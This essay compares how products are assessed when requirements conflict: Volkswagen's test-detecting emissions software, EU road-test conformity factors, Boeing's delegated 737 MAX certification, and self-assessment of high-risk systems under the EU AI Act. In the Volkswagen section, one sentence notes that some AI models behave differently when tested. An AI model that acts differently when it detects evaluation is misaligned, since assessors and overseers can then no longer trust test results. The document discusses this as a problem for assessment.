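Cars A and B comfortably passed the official test at a laboratory of California's air regulator, the Air Resources Board. On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre as in the laboratory. The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit, though they met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

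Some excess was expected, because the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had already found European diesels emitting four to seven times their limits on the road. Cool exhaust could account for part of the European excess, but it was a poor explanation for the American results, because the American road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory schedule includes a cold start, when NOx is normally higher. Car C's urea system also kept NOx within the limit in city traffic, though Car C was a larger vehicle that used more fuel.

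The fuel figures were much more reliable. Car A averaged 45 miles per gallon on the highway and 30 in town, against 39 and 29 on its label. Car B averaged 44 and 27, against 40 and 30. The comparison is rough because the routes differed from the label tests, but a buyer who kept fuel receipts would have found little to complain about, while no buyer could have noticed the NOx emissions.

### How the software detected the test

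The report did not name the cars or accuse anyone of cheating, and it drew conclusions only about the three vehicles tested. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified vehicles A and B as Volkswagens. California's regulator pursued the discrepancy, and Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the real cause only after the two agencies made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

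The engine computer held two sets of instructions, one of which Volkswagen intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA's notice of violation listed signals that the software used to choose between them: steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. A test is easy to detect because the car is on rollers, follows a published speed schedule and doesn't need to be steered. When the signals matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced their effect, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

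The EPA's notice of 18 September 2015 covered about 482,000 four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015 sold in the United States. Days later, Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

American rules required tests of used cars, which might have caught an ordinary defect. But those tests also took place on rollers, where the software would have turned the emission controls on again. Cars, unlike heavy trucks, did not have to meet limits on the road.

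Volkswagen had a commercial reason to treat testing and ordinary driving differently. Buyers pay for low fuel bills, strong acceleration and a fluid tank that seldom needs filling, while the harm from NOx falls mostly on other people. Because the test procedure was published, a manufacturer could design a car to clean its exhaust only during the test, and so sell the qualities buyers wanted and still hold the approval. Assessors of AI models face a similar difficulty, since some models behave differently when tested.

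Making the test less predictable helps, as does measuring the competing requirements together. A record of NOx emissions, fuel use and diesel exhaust fluid consumption over several weeks of ordinary driving would have shown the compromise Volkswagen had chosen for its customers' cars, which differed from the one measured in the laboratory.

### On-road testing and the conformity factor

Europe had begun work on road tests before the scandal. A Commission working group had considered two options: laboratory tests with random driving schedules, and road tests with portable measuring equipment. The second became the Real Driving Emissions test. Representatives of EU governments approved the procedure in May 2015, at first only for monitoring. In October 2015, a month after the American announcement, they approved binding limits for NOx.

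The road limits were looser than the laboratory limit. The law set them by multiplying the laboratory figure by a "conformity factor". With a factor of 2.1, a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit up to 168 on the road. The factor later fell in stages. The dates below come from DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the road test; AECC's *Light-duty vehicles*, an industry association's summary; and the UK government's *EM on an EU regulation to introduce Euro 6e emissions requirements* (2023).

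| Conformity factor for NOx | Road limit (mg/km) | New models | All new cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 | September 2017 | September 2019 |
| 1.5 | 120 | Planned for January 2020 | Replaced by 1.43 before it took effect |
| 1.43 | 114 | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| 1.10 | 88 | September 2023 | September 2024 |

The Commission defended the factor as an allowance for statistical and technical uncertainty. Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. If an instrument reads 10% too high, a car that emits 80 milligrams will register 88 and fail unless the rule allows for the error.

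Measurement error explains only part of the first factor. According to the Commission's figures, measurement uncertainty justified a factor of 1.5, or 40 extra milligrams. The other 48 milligrams gave manufacturers time to adapt. BusinessGreen reports in *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* that this concession followed industry lobbying. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argues in *Cities as the new environmental watchdog in the EU* that the factor weakened the limits.

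Even an honest allowance for error favours one side. In the IDx-DR trial, uncertainty worked against the manufacturer, because the whole confidence interval had to lie above the threshold. With the conformity factor, it works in the manufacturer's favour. A car that truly emits 110 milligrams would pass even if measured perfectly, because the pass mark is 114. A regulator may have good reasons to avoid failing compliant cars, but it then accepts that some cars over the limit will pass.

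The allowance also proved too large, as critics had said. The JRC estimated the necessary margin at 32% in 2020 and 23% in 2021, according to DieselNet, and the law now allows 10%. Although the factor of 2.1 loosened the formal limit, the resulting 168 milligrams still required many manufacturers to clean up their engines, because cars had been emitting several times the original limit with no binding road test.

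### What the EU courts decided

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to restrict polluting traffic, challenged the factor in court and won the first round in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union held that the NOx limit was an essential part of a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The Commission could write test procedures under that law but not change the limit. The judges added that, even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

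The court left the factors in force for a transitional period so that legislators could act. In June 2019 the Commission proposed writing them into the law. Parliament wanted to abolish them by the end of September 2022. The Council replied that the instruments were still too inaccurate, and by April 2021 the two had not agreed.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission had meanwhile appealed. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Bobek* (2021), the court's legal adviser agreed that the Commission had in practice amended the standard. The judges did not decide that question. In January 2022 they dismissed the cities' case because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains. The regulation governed the sale of cars, and cities remained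 free to restrict their use.

The final judgment therefore left the factor in force without ruling on whether the Commission had the power to set it. The question also matters outside car regulation, because a body with authority over only the test method can change the requirement by raising a tolerance, which has the same effect as raising the limit.

### What later checks found

The JRC reports that cars approved under road testing emit substantially less NOx than earlier types. DieselNet credits the test with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust NOx controls to diesels and with making particulate filters common on petrol cars.

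Researchers also used the method to test other manufacturers' vehicles. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder's *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* describes laboratory and road tests of five Jeep and Ram diesels made by Fiat Chrysler. In January 2017 the EPA accused the company of failing to disclose software that affected emissions in about 104,000 vehicles.

A road test also has known conditions, though much broader ones. The permitted temperatures were −7°C to 35°C, with the upper limit later raised to 38°C (ICCT, 2022), and the rules also restrict altitude gain and driving style. A manufacturer could still design a car that is clean only under those conditions.

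Checks after approval cover part of this gap. Since 2019, in-service checks have included road tests of cars up to five years old or driven up to 100,000 kilometres. A manufacturer may declare a maximum lower than the legal limit. It must then take corrective action if its cars exceed the declared maximum by more than the measurement margin, even if they meet the legal limit.

The next set of rules, Euro 7, began to apply to new car models on 29 November 2026, as Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) reported. All new cars must comply a year later, though small manufacturers have longer. Euro 7 requires the final road result to meet the limit itself, but the United Nations method for calculating that result keeps the 10% margin, according to DieselNet.

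Euro 7 also bans designs that make a car appear compliant in a test when it does not comply on the road. Authorities must use a variety of tests to look for cars that detect test conditions and then change their emission controls in ways the manufacturer has not documented. The Commission must also carry out checks, and recognised independent bodies may do so.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) also requires most new cars to monitor their own exhaust throughout their lives and transmit the results anonymously. Ordinary driving then also serves as a test, but only for large failures, because the monitors don't have to detect emissions below 2.5 times the limit. A car that emits twice the limit may therefore never trigger a warning.

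## The Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer assessing its own design

Boeing's employees carried out much of the assessment of its 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the company's compromise between competing requirements affected that assessment. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, false sensor readings led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Before the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, Boeing had considered unwanted activation of that software and judged that pilots would deal with it in time.

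### Hazard categories and delegated checks

Regulators approve airliners by type, as they do cars. The manufacturer must show by analysis, testing or both that the design meets each applicable rule. For systems critical to safe flight, it usually does so through a safety assessment. Engineers list the ways a system can fail and put each failure in one of four categories according to how serious its effects would be. Failures in the more serious categories have to be rarer.

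| Category | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or backup, or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly some deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The manufacturer proposes the category for each failure and so helps to decide which threshold applies. Rating a failure one category too low makes the limit 100 times looser, and rating it two categories too low makes it 10,000 times looser.

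Under delegation, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes this as common practice worldwide. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it lacks, but the regulator still has to supervise the work. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

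The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. Boeing's share reached nearly 90% within three years, according to Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, which cites charts by the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

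### Larger engines and a promise about training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. It put larger engines on the 737, a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Tests showed that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Without a fix, the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling requirements.

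Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

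The competing requirement was commercial. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money and takes pilots off the schedule. In a 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million. The MAX's chief project engineer told congressional investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

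MCAS helped the aircraft meet the handling requirement, but as a new flight-control function it might also require pilot training. This was a practical conflict, since Boeing could have met the handling requirement and paid for the training. Instead, in June 2013, its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the meeting minutes, emphasising a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority agreed to the plan.

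The training goal influenced other decisions too. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for a computer-based airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA also granted Boeing an exception to omit a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, accepting that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure suggests that such a system might have reduced the confusion in both accidents.

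### The hazard classification

Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight. It used the stricter "hazardous" category for less common flight conditions, but made that limit easier to meet by counting how seldom the aircraft would be in those conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes the calculation. Boeing took the chance of being in such conditions as 1 in 1,000 and multiplied it by the chance of a system failure. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was then enough, because

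10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

This allowance made the requirement for the hazardous category weaker than the limit of 1 in 100,000 that normally applies to a "major" rating. The panel considered the allowance inappropriate because Boeing took it from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

Both ratings also depended on what pilots would do. Under FAA guidance, Boeing could assume that pilots would recognise the problem, counteract it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing allowed them one second to recognise the malfunction and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in those four seconds, which a pilot should be able to correct. In nine seconds it would move the stabiliser about 2.4 degrees.

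The four seconds came from instructions for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The panel found no studies showing that the figure predicts airline pilots' response times, and traced the three-second part to guidance from 1968. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them.

Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". One slow response does not show how long pilots usually take, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not change the classification.

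Boeing's simulator tests also made the failure easier to recognise than it would be in flight. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so an airline crew would have to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one the test crews faced.

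Because MCAS had a low hazard rating, Boeing was under less pressure to add protections, and without them pilots were less likely to respond promptly. In 2012, Boeing considered an indicator to tell pilots when MCAS had failed to activate, but used an existing speed-trim warning instead. It also did not tell pilots that MCAS existed, although it was relying on them to correct the system's errors.

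### More authority, one sensor

Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tried the revised version in a simulator and that the hazard rating had not changed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had not reanalysed the effects of single or multiple failures. Checking how pilots responded to a given stabiliser movement would not have replaced that analysis, which might have shown how easily one faulty sensor could cause the movement.

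The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In 2015, a Boeing employee with delegated authority asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague saw no safety issue except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position. The chief project engineer later said that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

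A separate warning should have alerted pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and, with the consent of a delegated employee, postponed the repair until 2020. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA's acting head explained in 2019 that the safety rules did not require the warning, but that every aircraft had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

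### What the FAA knew

Insurance Journal (2020), citing the inspector general's timeline, reports that Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the engines and other changes. FAA flight-test staff later learned of a more powerful version of MCAS. According to Courthouse News, the agency's certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they had not learned of this version.

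Even a careful FAA reader would have struggled to piece together how MCAS worked. Boeing spread the description over several documents and did not update some of them after the redesign. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The agency at first kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

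Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

At least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents containing the result. The investigators accepted that some omissions of this kind broke no rule, so delegation could leave the FAA uninformed even when everyone followed the procedures.

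### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, during a Lion Air 737 MAX flight to Jakarta, a newly installed sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention using the cut-off switches.

The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each activation until the last few, which they did not fully reverse, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the symptoms of a false reading and an instruction to use the cut-off switches.

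On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar failure soon after leaving Addis Ababa. According to flight data, they apparently did use the cut-off switches, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The power appears to have been on again shortly before impact. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

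The crews of the three flights reacted differently from one another, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. Poor maintenance may have contributed to the Lion Air accident, but inexperience is a weak explanation, since the captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200.

### Findings and Boeing's replies

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might produce, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

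Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concludes that both had followed the established process, but that limitations in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves & Graves Statement*, leading House Republicans also held that the FAA had followed its process, using assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. The House committee's Democratic staff argued that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft proved that the certification system itself was flawed.

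These positions are compatible, because an assessor can follow every step and still accept a false assumption. But the compliance claim was open to doubt. The international panel asked the FAA to re-examine whether the MAX had met the rules on stall tests, the autopilot and the flight manual. MCAS also violated Boeing's own requirement that it "not interfere with dive recovery".

Boeing blamed a supplier for the inoperative sensor warning, although Boeing itself had tested the software in 2015 without noticing the fault. It said it would work with the FAA to review the NTSB's recommendations, according to HeraldNet's *Safety board*. The DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) notes that the company later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation. That is more than six times the most it could have owed Southwest under the training clause.

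### Reform of delegation

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and can no longer activate repeatedly, and pilots need simulator training. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail.

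The reform has not fully solved the problem of independence. An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. A 2023 Transportation Department review found that the FAA "lacks quantifiable human factors data" on pilots, according to Airlinerwatch (2023). In June 2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open. One is that the FAA change its rule on modified aircraft to properly cover new technology, such as MCAS, added to an old design.

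### Machine learning in European aircraft

MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing requirements for systems that do. It published its first regulatory proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and opened a three-month consultation. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works jointly with them (Level 2). It deals with technical assurance, human factors and ethics, as Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

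The specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, many of which providers assess themselves. EASA expects them to "maintain the current level of safety" while benefiting innovation and efficiency. This implies that a gain in efficiency could not justify a less safe aircraft. EASA's summary of the proposal gives no rule for resolving conflicts among the trustworthiness objectives themselves, such as when the most accurate model is also the hardest for a pilot to understand.

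An earlier EASA concept paper with guidance on Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning adjusts its objectives to the level of AI and the criticality of the application. This determines how much an applicant has to prove, but not which objective should take priority when they conflict. It also makes the initial judgement of criticality as important as it was for MCAS. If that judgement rests on the assumption that a pilot will notice and correct the system's mistakes, an assessor needs evidence from ordinary pilots dealing with realistic failures.

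## The EU AI Act: the provider sets and documents the balance

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, most providers of high-risk AI systems will need no outside approval before they sell them. The provider decides how to balance the law's requirements, records the decision, checks its own compliance and puts the system on the market. Authorities can examine this documentation afterwards. The 737 MAX, by contrast, still needed the FAA's approval, although Boeing's employees did much of the checking. The first of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators have postponed them to December 2027.

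### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. A system whose intended purpose is on the list is normally high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents, but must record its reasons.

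The other large group of high-risk AI systems consists of regulated products and their safety components, where the law on the product already requires an independent assessment. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives MRI scanners as an example.

A chatbot's category therefore depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, marks exams or prioritises emergency calls is high-risk. One that tells customers when their parcel will arrive is not high-risk, so its provider only has to meet the transparency rules. People must know that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. Authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*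 (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) lists answering questions, automating work, and providing comfort on a bad day as possible intended purposes of ChatGPT. If an employer adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it. The original developer then has to supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system. If the developer's terms of use say this, the employer could have to document trade-offs that the developer made and does not have to explain.

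### The requirements and who checks them

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. The conflicts in the right-hand column are examples of what a provider might face, and the Act does not list them. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system.

| Article | What the provider must do | A possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Reducing one risk can increase another |
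| 10 | Use suitable, representative data and look for bias | Testing for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which privacy law restricts |
| 11 and 12 | Keep technical documentation and automatic logs | Detailed logs of conversations can expose private matters |
| 13 | Give deployers understandable information | The most accurate model may be the hardest to explain |
| 14 | Enable people to oversee the system | Human reviewers may overrule correct results |
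| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Training a model to resist manipulation can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs |

The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that the provider assesses its own system for every Annex III use except biometrics. *Annex VI*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the legal text, describes this procedure as "based on internal control". The provider confirms that its quality management meets the rules, compares its documentation with the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. If an authority later finds that the system does not comply, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

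A provider of biometric systems may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority does this instead. Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added.

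Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body reads the provider's file and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It has access to the training and test data where relevant, but to the trained model only after all other reasonable means of checking compliance have failed. If the system does not comply, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons.

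### Two clauses on conflicting requirements

Article 9(4) and Annex IV put the documented-balance rule into law. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers choosing measures to reduce risk to consider how the requirements interact, and to aim to minimise risks while "achieving an appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include "the decisions about any possible trade-off made" in the technical solutions that the provider adopted to comply.

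Neither clause ranks the requirements or defines an appropriate balance. Article 9(5) also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, and a notified body or a market surveillance authority may disagree later.

Other clauses limit the provider's freedom. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and address the remaining risks through safeguards and information. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, so it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results. In the documentation, it must also justify the metrics and report the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use it.

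Suppose a company develops a chatbot that interviews applicants for warehouse jobs and recommends whom to invite. It builds three versions and compares their recommendations with those of experienced recruiters. The last column shows how much less accurate each version is for non-native speakers.

| Version | Correct recommendations | Gap for non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12 points |
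| 2 | 86% | 4 points |
| 3 | 85% | 12 points |

If the company submits version 3, an assessor who knows about the others has strong grounds to reject it. Version 2 is better on both measures, so unless it is worse in some other way, the company has not reduced risk as far as is technically feasible.

Version 1 is harder to reject. The company could argue that its higher overall accuracy gives more applicants a correct result. An assessor might reply that a 12-point gap creates an unacceptable risk of discrimination, but the Act contains no number that would prove it, and another assessor might accept the gap. (Equality law applies separately and might forbid the system anyway.) The assessor would have stronger grounds for rejection if the company had kept no record of the trade-off, chosen its threshold after seeing the results, or tested only native speakers. An assessor can identify these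 defects in procedure or evidence without deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

The assessor may never learn about version 2. Annex IV requires the provider to document its decisions about trade-offs, but it does not explicitly require the scores of the designs that the provider rejected. A notified body can demand those scores as further evidence, and it should, because without them it cannot tell whether the trade-off was necessary.

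The clause on trade-offs also covers only solutions the provider adopted to meet the Act's own requirements. Volkswagen's compromise was between a legal limit and qualities car buyers wanted. A chatbot maker that gave up some accuracy to save computing costs could argue it had nothing to record under this clause. It would still have to describe its key design choices, its reasons for them and what it designed the system to optimise, which might reveal the compromise to a careful reader.

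### Four choices behind "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". In its instructions to the standards bodies, the Commission explained accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its provider designed it for, which is broader than the share of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that a provider must make before it can claim it meets this requirement. Each involves a value judgement as well as statistics. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles.

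The provider starts by choosing a metric. One app's developer claimed that it detected melanoma with 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program could come close to this figure by labeling every mole harmless. The invented results below are for two models that examine the same 10,000 moles, 100 of which are melanomas.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 95 | 60 |
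| Harmless moles flagged | 500 | 40 |
| Accuracy (correct answers out of all answers) | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Recall, or sensitivity (melanomas found out of all melanomas) | 95% | 60% |
| Precision (melanomas out of all flagged moles) | 16% | 60% |

Model 2 has higher accuracy and precision, and Model 1 has higher recall. A program that never flagged anything would have 99% accuracy, which is higher than Model 1's.

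Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. A provider could instead count each missed melanoma as U times as bad as a false alarm. The total harm is then 5U + 500 for Model 1 and 40U + 40 for Model 2, which are equal when U is about 13. Anyone who considers a missed melanoma more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer Model 1. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such factor is ethically controversial, since it assumes that people can weigh a death against the efficiency of a health service.

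The next choice is how to balance several metrics. Developers often combine precision and recall in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

A higher β gives recall more influence, and people often describe β = 2 as treating recall as twice as important as precision. With β = 2, Model 2 still scores higher than Model 1, by 60% to 48%. But in an ordinary weighted average that counts recall twice, Model 1 scores higher, by 69% to 60%. Two developers with the same stated priority could choose different models because they used different formulas.

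The researchers favour reporting the metrics separately because it makes the balance easier to see. The Act requires separate figures for groups of people, but does not explicitly require them for different metrics. A provider that reports the metrics separately has to set a threshold for each one.

The third choice concerns measurement. A test set should resemble the patients doctors will use the software on. Developers usually try to achieve this with stratified sampling, which keeps the shares of chosen characteristics constant. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 100 melanomas average 2.5 per combination. A developer with limited data may match each characteristic separately and end up with the right shares of women and of Black patients but hardly any Black women.

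Recall estimates based on few cases are also very uncertain. Model 1's recall of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98%. If the test included only six melanomas on dark skin and the model found five, the interval for that group would be about 44% to 97%. The provider could truthfully document 83% recall for these patients, but six cases are too few to show reliably how well the software works for them.

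Developers must also decide what to do with several photographs of the same patient. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in either the training data or the test data gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes the individual photographs harder to stratify.

Finally, the provider sets the acceptance threshold. If it compares the software with doctors, it must decide whether to use the average doctor or the best one, and whether the software must outperform that doctor on every metric. The answer depends on how people will use the software. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists. A lower standard may be enough for software that supplements visits to a general practitioner. If no existing procedure is comparable, the provider has to judge directly how much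 harm is acceptable.

They conclude that prescribed metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work under the Act. This is convincing for high-risk systems as a whole, since no single number suits both exam marking and border control, but less so for a narrow task. The FDA and IDx agreed on thresholds for one eye-screening device, and European legislators set a NOx limit for all diesel cars. Regulators could likewise set thresholds for melanoma software once they had settled its role and intended patients.

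### The European standards

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but providers who follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The first is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a cross-sector standard within a broader suite. The EU's Official Journal now cites it. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision. It covers the provider's organisation and procedures, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A company that follows it can presume that its quality management complies, but not that its chatbot's accuracy does.

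The standards on the system requirements are still drafts. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set their own risk criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the hard value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement authorities. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, cannot require equality on every fairness measure because of the impossibility result.

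There are good reasons to leave the levels open. The same standards must cover credit scoring, exam marking and border control, and researchers disagree on acceptable error rates for most of these uses. A fixed number would also become outdated as models improve. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group would leave such policy decisions to governments rather than standards bodies.

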